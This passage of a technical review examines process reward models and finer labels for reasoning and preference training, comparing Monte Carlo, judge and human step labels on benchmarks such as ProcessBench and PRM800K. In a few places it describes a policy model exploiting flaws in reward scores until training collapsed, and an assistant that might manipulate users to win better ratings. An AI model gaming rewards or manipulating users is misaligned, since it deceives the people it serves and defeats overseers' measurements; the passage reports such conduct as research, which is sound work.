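The Monte Carlo and judge labels cover the same problems and solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is the best available estimate of how much fresh labels helped in this setting. The judge labels' advantage came from the harder problems; on grade-school problems the Monte Carlo labels did better, by 74.0 to 60.9. The human labels cover different problems and solutions, so their lead can't be attributed entirely to human labeling. Still, they produced the best PRM on both olympiad-level datasets, even though there were far fewer of them and they all came from the MATH dataset.

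The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on Best-of-8. Only one percentage point separates the highest score from the lowest, and a plain majority vote over the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%. But a team that looked only at this column would choose the PRM that was worst at finding mistakes.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to Best-of-8, which checks only the final answer and so has the same flaw as outcome labels. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. These rates are for open models from 2024, and current models may well do better on the same problems.

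A PRM that gives high scores to solutions with a right answer but a faulty step isn't penalized in Best-of-8. A PRM that detects the faulty step may even get a lower Best-of-8 score, if it then ranks a tidier solution with a wrong answer higher.

The 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench are therefore the most direct test of whether step labels have removed the answer key's bias. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the faulty step. Averaged over the four datasets, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model found it in 3.8% of cases when trained on Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels and in 38.2% when trained on human labels. These averages are somewhat unreliable because GSM8K contributes only 7 cases but counts as much as Omni-MATH, which contributes 259. On Omni-MATH alone, the figures were 1.2% and 28.2%.

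So the Monte Carlo PRM scored every step separately but still inherited nearly all of the answer key's inability to detect solutions that reached the correct answer by luck.

The position of the lowest step score is another clue. When a developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score, that step largely decides the ranking. On solutions by one Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues found that four publicly released PRMs, including Wang and colleagues', gave the final step the lowest score more than 40% of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were acting much like outcome reward models. A low final score is sometimes deserved, since a solution can go wrong in its last line, but Zhang and colleagues' own PRMs scored the final step lowest much less often on the same solutions.

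Monte Carlo PRMs also picked better answers when the developer used only the last score. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the lowest score or the product of all the scores worked better. This makes sense because a Monte Carlo score is a chance of finishing correctly, which already takes account of the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk more than once.

### Keeping the labels that a judge confirms

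To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues combined sampling with the model judge. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, or both found no error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding mistakes than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on the full set of judge labels.

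A rough calculation shows why keeping only the labels on which the judge and the completer agree might match the judge without beating it. Suppose the judge misses the wrong step in the example 30% of the time, the completer's hard label misses it 57% of the time, and their misses are independent. Both miss it in 17% of cases and both catch it in 30%, so 36% of the labels kept are wrong. That is clearly better than the completer's 57% but slightly worse than the judge's 30%. If the two tend to miss the same mistakes, as two Qwen models might, more of the kept labels will be wrong.

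The method worked very well at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues filtered three million samples down to 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge scored 61.2 when they prompted it to find the errors directly. The PRM also found the faulty step in 53.9% of the solutions with correct answers, and its Best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6% finally beat the majority vote. Because the PRM outperformed the judge, the sampled labels probably contributed something, although the size of the training set may explain part of the gain.

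Hard and soft labels performed about equally before the filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests afterwards. Once the judge has confirmed that a step is sound, its hard label is correctly 1, while its soft label may be 0.3 because the completer often fails to solve the rest of the problem. In this case the finer label is more biased. Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason and add that eight completions give a crude estimate.

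### Splitting an outcome model's score

Some developers skip the sampling and take step scores from an outcome reward model. EurusPRM, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, does this with a convenient piece of algebra. The outcome score of a solution is a constant times

ln [ P(solution | trained model) / P(solution | reference model) ].

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this score splits exactly into one piece per token. Adding the pieces within a step gives a step score. The training labels record only whether whole solutions were right, and training fits the total score to those labels. Yin and colleagues similarly fit segment scores to preferences between whole replies.

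The two EurusPRM models scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, and wrongly faulted more than half of the correct grade-school solutions. Yet they could still be good at picking answers. In *SCAN*, a paper on cleaning up Monte Carlo labels, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several PRMs on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The later EurusPRM model averaged 57.4% in Best-of-8, against 56.3% for a PRM trained on human labels and 53.2% for a majority vote. But it did worse than a majority vote in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used solutions by the stronger Qwen model.

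An ordinary outcome reward model can find some errors without any special algebra. Zhang and colleagues cut solutions off after each step and had a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model score each partial solution. It reached 38.9 on ProcessBench, ahead of both EurusPRM models and Wang and colleagues' PRM, which scored 31.5. It is about ten times the size of those models, so it may have done better because it learned more mathematics in pretraining.

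### What sampling adds

One could object that Monte Carlo estimation does more than rearrange old labels. The completions are new text, and the program checks each one against the answer key. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step gives 80 new results, which can differ from the original result.

Suppose a solution contains an unsound step but reaches the right answer by luck, so its outcome label is 1. If completions from that step succeed only 10% of the time, the step's soft label averages 0.10, which is much closer to the correct label of 0. Sampling removes most of the bias here because the luck does not usually repeat across completions.

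Sampling more completions can't expose a mistake that the completer reliably repairs. If completions from the false step "481 is prime" reach the correct answer 90% of the time, the soft label will be about 0.90 however many are sampled, because each is checked only against the same final answer. The remaining bias therefore depends on how often the completer recovers from mistakes, and better completers recover more often. Ding and colleagues point out that a very capable model on a very easy problem may always reach the correct answer, even from a wrong start.

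A stronger completer is therefore not a dependable way to get better labels. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers helped on grade-school problems, but Xie and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The labels were 66.5% accurate with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and 63.1% accurate with a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model. The findings may differ because the completers date from different years. Completers in 2023 often failed, so a better one mostly reduced the number of sound steps marked wrong. Later models are better at correcting themselves, which can cause wrong steps to be marked sound.

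For some purposes, though, developers want to know the chance of finishing correctly. In a search, a program proposes several possible next steps, keeps the most promising and repeats. A step can be true and lead nowhere, and a model that predicts success will give such a step a low score, while a model that checks correctness won't. Zhang and colleagues accept this. When they used their largest PRM to choose the best of eight candidates at every step, final accuracy was 66.6%, practically the same as the 66.5% from using an outcome reward model to pick among eight whole solutions.

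Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, build their labels for this use. They start with six completions per step and add more, up to 32, where the success rate is still uncertain. They then train the PRM on the estimated rates as soft labels. With this PRM, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 76.2% of a set of MATH problems, more than with any other PRM they tried. Their method treats the error in a label purely as noise, which is correct if the target is the completer's success rate. If the target is whether the step is right, more completions make the wrong step's label of 0.10 steadier but don't correct it.

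### Attempts to repair the labels

Ding and colleagues tried to clean the labels without a judge. They first ran Monte Carlo estimation on ProcessBench solutions, where the experts' answers were available. The sampled labels were wrong about the first error in 51.8% of cases with one Qwen completer and 56.2% with a Llama completer. Some labels placed the error too early because the completer failed from a sound step. Others placed it too late or missed it because the completer recovered from the error.

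Their main tool is a number they call self-confidence, the share of attempts in which the completer solves the problem from scratch. They keep only problems on which this is high, and they correct the success rate c of a step by

corrected label = min(c / self-confidence, 1).

Suppose the completer solves a problem 30% of the time and also succeeds 30% of the time after a sound first step. The corrected label is then 1, which is right for a sound step. This is a correction for bias, and the paper calls it that, even though it describes the overall problem as noise. The correction assumes that a weak completer lowers every success rate by the same proportion.

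The correction can raise a label but never lower it, because it divides by self-confidence, which can't exceed 1. A wrong step with a 10% success rate on the same problem would go from 0.10 to 0.33. To deal with late detection, Ding and colleagues use soft labels for the steps just before the point where all completions fail, since the real mistake often lies there. Steps further back keep their hard labels.

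The resulting PRM, trained on 197,000 samples, scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. The abstract compares this with the 19.9 that the untrained base model scored when prompted to criticise solutions. The gain over Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo PRM, which scored 40.1, is smaller, at about 19 points, but it took less than a quarter of the data. The new PRM also scored slightly higher than the PRM trained on human labels (56.5), but it approved far fewer of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench (47.8%, compared with 87.3%).

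The share of wrong labels also fell, to 29.4% with the Qwen completer and 19.1% with the Llama one. Some of this drop presumably comes from leaving out hard problems. Qwen, the stronger completer, had the higher share of wrong labels. This fits the other evidence, because its mistakes were mostly recoveries on problems that were easy for it, and the method keeps those problems. Ding and colleagues also treat every step of a solution with a correct answer as correct, without sampling from its steps. They acknowledge that errors in such solutions stay undetected, so the answer key's original bias remains.

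To address the recoveries, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful completion and decide whether it explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, they counted the completion as a failure for that step. They too describe the problem as label noise, but they also report that the labels disagree with human ones however many completions are sampled. An error that more sampling cannot remove is a bias, and reading the completions provides new information about it. The PRM's score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

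The labels themselves improved less than this might suggest. With the completer used for the training data, agreement with PRM800K's human labels rose from 66.5% to 69.3%, so nearly a third of the labels were still wrong by that standard. One reason is that the method doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which the completer fails to reach the right answer.

Xie and colleagues used the PRM to revise its own training data. After each round of training, the PRM scored every step again, and its score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a set amount. Three rounds brought the result to 57.4. This method treats the remaining error as noise. If a step has a wrong label while similar steps have right ones, the PRM's score will tend to differ from the wrong label and replace it. But if all the similar steps have the same wrong label, the PRM will learn the mistake, and its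 scores will match the labels too closely to trigger a correction.

ProcessBench relies on expert judgements, so the 13-point gain can't just reflect the PRM's consistency with itself. Many of the leftover errors must have been irregular enough to correct this way, or pretraining must have already taught the model enough to avoid them. But on OlympiadBench, the final PRM still rejected about 40% of correct solutions.

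## Step labels judged directly by people or models

Step labels from people or models that read each step can correct bias in the answer key, which labels computed from final answers tend to keep. But these readers have their own biases, and training on their labels can add more.

### An early comparison on grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on problems written in ordinary language. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. The trace error is the share of solutions with the right answer in which a human reader finds at least one wrong step. An answer check passes every solution with the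 right answer, so the trace error measures how often it accepts flawed reasoning.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

In the table, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and a reward model helped choose among them.

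| How the model trained | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model's scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human solutions, then reinforcement learning on a PRM's scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, the final answers improve modestly, while wrong steps become about a third as common. A team that checked only answers would miss the drop in wrong steps.

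The reward model in the middle row learned only from final answers, yet it removed most of the bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that it agreed with 85% of human step labels but only 77% of the outcome labels used to train it. Their explanation is that recognising a bad step is easier than predicting whether an answer is right, which would require solving the problem. They warn that this result may not carry over to other subjects. On grade-school problems, a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, so the outcome labels contained little of the bias to begin with. Right answers reached through wrong steps were far more common in the olympiad-level solutions that Zheng and colleagues examined.

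Two people read each of about 200 solutions per model and often disagreed, so the trace error rates are very uncertain. If a wrong step counts only when both readers marked it, the rate falls from 12.4% to 2.1% in the top row and from 3.8% to 0.5% in the bottom row, which is about four solutions against one. If one reader's mark is enough, the rates are 22.8% and 7.1%. The top row has the higher rate either way.

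The readers agreed on 87% of these solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so two people who marked a few of them wrong at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. When readers looked for the first mistake in the training data, which included many wrong answers, kappa was 0.915. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team had already dropped the readers who disagreed most. A solution with a wrong answer often contains one obvious mistake, but the flaw can be subtle when the answer is right, which is the case where a team needs step labels to correct the answer key.

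### How people labelled PRM800K

Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected them for 75,000 solutions to harder problems and released them as PRM800K. They told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. Labellers first had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of a 30-question test. For nearly all of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution.

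The researchers wanted labels where their current PRM was making mistakes, so they mostly showed people solutions that it scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have overrated at least one step in each of these. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. This uses labelling effort efficiently, but few solutions with a right answer and a bad step got into the data. A PRM therefore has to learn what bad steps look like mostly from solutions with wrong answers, and then recognise them in solutions with right answers. This partly works, since the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on these labels found the faulty step in over a third of the solutions that reached the right answer despite having one.

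Lightman and colleagues also let labellers see the correct final answer, though not a worked solution, to help them catch their own misunderstandings. But a labeller who knows that a solution's answer is wrong will probably keep looking until they find a mistake, while one who knows it is right may read more generously. Uesato and colleagues, whose labellers had a full reference solution, note that a person rating a step may be judging the step itself or deferring to whether the final answer was correct. If they are deferring, the step label adds little information to the outcome label. One way to check for this is to have some solutions labelled by people who can't see the answer.

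### How much of the gain came from finer labels

When the large PRM trained on this data chose among 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than an outcome reward model. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. But the outcome model had trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many, so these results can't show what the labels contributed.

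Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Human labels for it would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the labellers. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled each set in three ways:

- The answer key gave one verdict on the whole solution.
- The large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution, counting it as correct only if every step passed.
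- The large PRM labelled each step, up to the first one it rejected.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained small reward models on step labels, on a large process reward model's (PRM's) verdicts on whole solutions, or on verdicts from an answer key, and had each model choose the best of 500 solutions. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on the answer key's.

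These two results have different causes. The answer key and the PRM's whole-solution verdict are equally coarse, so granularity can't explain the difference between them. The PRM's verdict is better because it can reject a solution that reached the right answer by luck. This removes bias even if the small model is never trained on step labels, because the PRM has already checked the steps before giving its verdict. The step labels come from the same judgements as that verdict, so they contain the same mistakes. But they also give the location of the first error in a failed solution, which the small model would otherwise have to infer.

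Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which kind of outcome label makes the fairer baseline. The answer key is the more literal form of outcome supervision, but they think MATH may exaggerate its main weakness, since correct answers reached by faulty reasoning could be rarer elsewhere. They prefer the PRM's verdict on the whole solution and invite readers to decide for themselves. The choice should depend on what a team wants to know. The PRM's verdict is the right baseline for testing whether locating errors helps a model learn. A team worried about lucky answers should compare with the answer key, because that is the signal it would be replacing.

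Best-of-500 has the same limit here as Best-of-8, since the researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers.

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between step labels and outcome labels, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to the number of labels. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew. Their explanation seems plausible, although their problems were also harder and left more room for lucky answers.

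### Why a smaller question can get a better answer

The easiest way to judge a whole solution is to look at the last line. Someone judging whether line six follows from line five can rely less on that shortcut and has less to keep in mind. Lightman and colleagues point out that where no answer key exists, confirming that a solution is correct already means checking for a first mistake. Step labels then take little extra work, because they record what the reader had to work out anyway.

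For step labels to be more accurate, judging a step has to be much easier than judging a whole solution, because mistakes accumulate across steps. If a reader wrongly faults 2% of sound steps and the mistakes are independent, that reader will wrongly fault 18% of sound ten-step solutions (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Someone who judged each solution as a whole and wrongly faulted 10% of the sound ones would do better. A second reader can catch many independent mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that both readers share.

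Uesato and colleagues expect the choice between process and outcome to matter more outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound steps too. But an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. If people instead judged each action when the assistant took it, an action would earn no extra reward for making users easier to please later. The argument is sensible, but experiments on grade-school arithmetic can't test it.

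### When a model does the judging

Having a language model judge steps costs far less than paying people to do it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a PRM trained on a model judge's labels was better at finding errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse than one trained on human labels.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither human labels nor answer keys. They take the solutions in PRM800K without their labels and write a plus or minus sign after each step, up to a supposed first mistake. An ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B, then assigns a probability to each sign. The method scores many solutions together, so the model can use some as context for others, and trains a PRM to place first mistakes where the combined probability is highest.

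The labels are fresh, since each step was assessed, but they contain whatever misconceptions Qwen has. The method also introduced a bias. The combined probability could be very high when the labels put the first mistake at the same position in every solution in a batch, regardless of where the real mistakes were, and the researchers had to correct for this.

On ProcessBench, the PRM averaged 48.4, against 37.2 for the same language model judging each solution separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. In Best-of-8, however, it averaged 60.1%, and an otherwise similar PRM trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. All ten PRMs in that comparison fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test barely separated them.

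The two PRMs did perform differently in reinforcement learning, where the one trained on human labels did worse. When it supplied the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed within 50 iterations because the model learned to exploit flaws in the scores. With the unsupervised PRM, training ran to the end with no sign of this. On a general-purpose model of the same size, both PRMs eventually failed. Human labels evidently don't guarantee a reward that remains reliable under optimisation. However, the labels themselves may not be why the human-labelled PRM did worse, since the two PRMs also had different training objectives. The researchers have not fully explained the result.

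### Correct labels can still produce biased scores

Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. To compensate, they treated a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, but some errors still got through. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up as they started. The PRM accepted a well-worded but incorrect step, which says that there are five ways to swap balls of the same colour because there are five colours. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

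Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that this is a general problem and that much of it arises in training. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A solution can have many good steps before its first bad one, so most steps in a dataset can be correct even when most solutions fail.

An imbalance like this can make a PRM score wrong steps too highly even if every label is right. If a PRM can't distinguish between 100 steps, of which 73 are correct, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives each of them a score of 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.5, all 100 pass. The average score matches the share of correct steps, but each of the 27 wrong steps scores 0.73 instead of 0.

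The PRMs that Agrawal and colleagues compared mostly fit this description. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones, and ReasonEval-7B rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B was an exception, rejecting 73.9% of wrong steps, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

Their remedy, called PRISM, trains on matched comparisons. Each comparison consists of one correct and one wrong next step after the same opening, and the loss is

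−ln σ( r(correct step) − r(wrong step) ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to steps. Every pair contains one step of each kind, so the PRM gains nothing from knowing that most steps are correct. It can lower the loss only by finding a difference between the two.

PRM800K's existing labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. The researchers created many more by taking a step from later in a solution and treating it as a wrong next step at an earlier point. For example, a step might give the roots of an equation before any of the algebra is done, so the roots may be right but don't yet follow. They trained on the easy pairs first, then the harder ones. They left out pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because these made training unstable, but these pairs were also the clearest cases of the bias.

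The table gives the results on PRMBench, starting from Qwen-PRM-7B.

| Further training | Pairs | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Each step on its own | 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Matched comparisons | 12,000 | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 132,000 | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The second row is the important control. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-PRM-7B on filtered Monte Carlo labels, so PRM800K's human labels could have improved it simply by being better. But the larger set of steps barely helped when the PRM learned from them one at a time. Adding comparisons and the easy-to-hard order cut the share of wrong steps it passed by a further 20 points. Part of this PRM's bias must therefore have come from how it was trained, and hiring more labellers would not have removed that part.

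Some of the improvement is just greater strictness, since PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps. Strictness doesn't explain all of the improvement on PRMBench, because the average of the two error rates fell from 36.8% to 29.9%. The ProcessBench results are less encouraging. After three rounds of the training, the PRM found the first error in 58.5% of faulty OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but approved only 72.6% of correct ones, down from 85.5%. Its overall score there fell slightly.

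The PRMBench gains were also uneven. The score for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps, rose from 52.1 to 59.7, while the score for soundness stayed at 71.0. This roughly fits the aim of teaching a PRM to reject steps that come too early. PRISM seems to have been better at correcting credit for steps that don't belong than for false ones.

### Adding and multiplying step scores

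Even accurate step scores can produce a biased overall score. Best-of-N and many forms of reinforcement learning need one number per solution, and the method used to combine the step scores can favour long or short solutions. If a process reward model gives every step 0.95, for example, multiplying the scores favours short solutions, while adding them favours long ones.

| Method | 4 steps | 10 steps |
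|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average or minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A sum strongly favours the longer solution, although none of its steps is better, so it rewards padding in reinforcement learning.

Multiplying step scores favours shorter solutions, which can be justified. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution is less likely to be entirely correct than a four-step one. But a step is often just a line of text, and someone could split the same four-step solution into ten lines without changing the mathematics. If the PRM's scores were true probabilities, each shorter line would then score about 0.98, and the product would still be 0.81. If the PRM rarely scores any line above 0.95, the product falls to 0.60 because of the line breaks.

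Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores and noted its slight bias against longer solutions. Choosing the product over the minimum made little difference in their Best-of-N tests, where the product got 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. The minimum is not perfectly neutral either, because if scores vary at random, a ten-step solution is more likely to include a low one than a four-step solution. In their reinforcement learning, Gadetsky and colleagues followed earlier work by Cheng and colleagues and used an approximate minimum, so that a solution's reward is roughly the score of its weakest step and padding does not raise it.

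Uesato and colleagues avoided having to choose how to combine step scores by labelling each step according to whether everything up to that point was correct. The last step's score therefore covers the whole solution. None of these methods corrects a PRM that gives longer steps higher scores.

### When the judges share a mistake

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers tasks that differ from those discussed so far because we can't assume a careful reader will tell a good step from a bad one. Human judgement of these tasks is systematically flawed, whereas people judge some other tasks well even without clear criteria, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper is mainly about research into whether an advanced AI system is safe to deploy. Researchers can't settle that by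 deploying the system and waiting to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to judge how much indirect tests reveal about its safety.

Splitting the task into parts might help. "Is this system safe?" is nearly impossible to answer directly, but a competent reader can check whether an experiment's code measures what the researchers claim it does. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They call it an open question how often this holds for safety research. Some parts remain hard to judge, such as how well results from a deliberately flawed small model apply to a much larger one.

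The main argument against relying on step labels is that the same misconception can affect every step. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The paper uses this as an example of experts' shared misjudgement, but the example also shows why finer checking may not help. A physicist of the time could have checked a calculation of the Earth's speed through the aether line by line and approved every line, because the mistake was in a premise he accepted and all the lines shared. Step labels from such physicists would be detailed and consistent, but they would have the same bias as a verdict on the whole calculation.

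Step labels can also miss flaws that aren't in any single step. A proof might cover positive and negative numbers but omit zero. Every line is valid, so the proof gets full marks when each line is labelled separately. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a statistical version of this problem in research, where ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is safe. If each paper independently had a 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be 10%. Someone who reviewed the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

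Training makes these weaknesses more serious. A model that learns from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Judging its work in smaller pieces helps only to the extent that people notice more mistakes that way.

On some tasks, a team can measure whether judging work in parts reduces bias or only noise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't, with the experts' answers as a proxy for the truth. A team could give one group of non-experts whole pieces of work and another group the same work in parts. If the second group approves the same wrong conclusions but its members agree more closely, splitting the work has reduced the noise in their judgements but not the bias.

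## Finer preference judgements

No answer key can settle whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful, so developers train chatbots largely on what raters prefer. Some have made this preference data finer by adding rating levels, by spreading one preference over the sentences or tokens of a reply, or by asking about each quality separately. The first two methods often involve no new judgement. Asking separate questions does, but raters can bring the same bias to their answers.

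### More rating levels

Liu and colleagues tested their theory of rating levels on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs of replies. They had a 27-billion-parameter reward model score both replies in each pair and did not use the dataset's own labels. They divided the difference between the scores by a constant and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the result into p, the probability that reply A is better.

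They made four kinds of label from p. The continuous label is p itself, and the yes-or-no label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For three and five levels, they picked at random between the two levels on either side of p, with probabilities that kept the average at p. If p is 0.7, a three-level label is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4.

They then trained two small reward models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, on each kind of label. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five training runs, on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher. The variance column shows values calculated for p = 0.7.

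| Labels | Variance at p = 0.7 | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three-level | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five-level | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Continuous | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, which also removes most of the variance. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset rose by at most half a point.

These results show that less noise helps, but they can't show whether finer labels remove bias. All four kinds of label have the same average, so they all keep any bias in the large model's scores. Accuracy on RewardBench can rise even if that bias remains, because the large model ranked first on that benchmark at the time, and a small model that copies it more closely learns more of its correct judgements along with its biases. To find out whether finer labels remove bias, the researchers would have had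 to test for it directly, for instance by changing only the length of a reply.

The noise was also simulated, and there was a lot of it. On held-out pairs, the small models' cross-entropy loss against p was about 0.57 whichever labels they had trained on. If that is close to the lowest loss possible, the yes-or-no labels contradicted the large model's own preference in at least a quarter of cases. Human raters may be more consistent, in which case a team would gain less from extra levels.

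The extra levels add information when people use them. A rater who marks one reply "slightly better" shows how strong the preference is, but not whether length caused it. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. This may have removed some length bias by accident, since length should matter most when two replies are otherwise close. It would also have removed real but small differences in quality.

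Ties could be more useful against bias. If raters call a long and a short reply equal, the reward model has evidence that length alone shouldn't change the score. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs, although their ties also came from the large reward model. Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but it was so overconfident when wrong that its loss was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time. Making a quarter of the pairs ties cut the loss to 0.60 and raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9%. Llama's loss fell too, but its RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. With half the pairs tied, both models did slightly worse on RewardBench than without ties. This suggests that ties mainly taught the models not to exaggerate differences.

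### Sentence scores inferred from whole replies

Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, a paper from Google DeepMind, infer a score for each sentence from labels on whole responses. To do this, they have to assume how sentence labels combine into the response label, and they use a different rule for different tasks:

- The minimum. A summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is.
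- The maximum. A passage answers a question if any sentence in it does.
- The average. In a comparison of two replies, each reply's score is the mean of its sentences' scores.

A model scores every sentence, the rule combines the scores, and training adjusts the model until the combined scores match the response labels. Under the minimum rule, a "faithful" label means that every sentence is faithful, while an "unfaithful" label means only that at least one sentence is not. A preference between two replies doesn't determine the score of any single sentence, so the sentence scores depend heavily on the averaging assumption.

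That assumption can produce a strange result when raters favour length. Suppose reply A is one useful sentence, and reply B is the same sentence plus two sentences of padding. Raters choose B 60% of the time. *FRACTAL* predicts this share as

score(B) / (score(A) + score(B)),

so B's average has to be 1.5 times A's. If the useful sentence scores 0.4, B has to average 0.6, which requires each padding sentence to score 0.7:

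(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6.

The padding now scores higher than the useful sentence. Other pairs in the data would change these numbers, but a team that used sentence scores to penalise padding could end up rewarding it. Adding the scores instead of averaging them would give each padding sentence only 0.1, which is still positive.

Makhija and colleagues found that response labels alone weren't enough, so they added outside information. Their main addition was the assumption that a sentence is more likely to be good if its meaning is close to that of the question or source passage. They measured this closeness by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the texts. They also assumed that similar sentences tend to deserve the same label.

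The table shows how well the resulting scores separated good sentences from bad ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gets 0.5.

| Source of the sentence scores | Preferences between answers | Maths solutions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question or source | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.632 |
| Response labels | 0.511 | 0.562 | 0.747 |
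| *FRACTAL*, which uses both | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.815 |
| Labels on individual sentences or steps | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.878 |

Response labels helped with the maths solutions and summaries, where the minimum rule is reasonable. With preferences, *FRACTAL* did no better than the similarity measure alone. Makhija and colleagues say it recovered about 80% of the performance of direct labels (0.537 divided by 0.652), but guessing, which scores 0.5, would recover 77% by the same calculation. Measured from 0.5, *FRACTAL* recovered about a quarter of the gain from direct labels, and nearly all of that came from the similarity measure.

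The similarity measure adds new information, so these scores can depart from the raters' preferences. But the measure has its own bias, since a sentence that just repeats the source scores well. On two other datasets, similarity alone did worse than guessing, with scores of 0.455 and 0.408.

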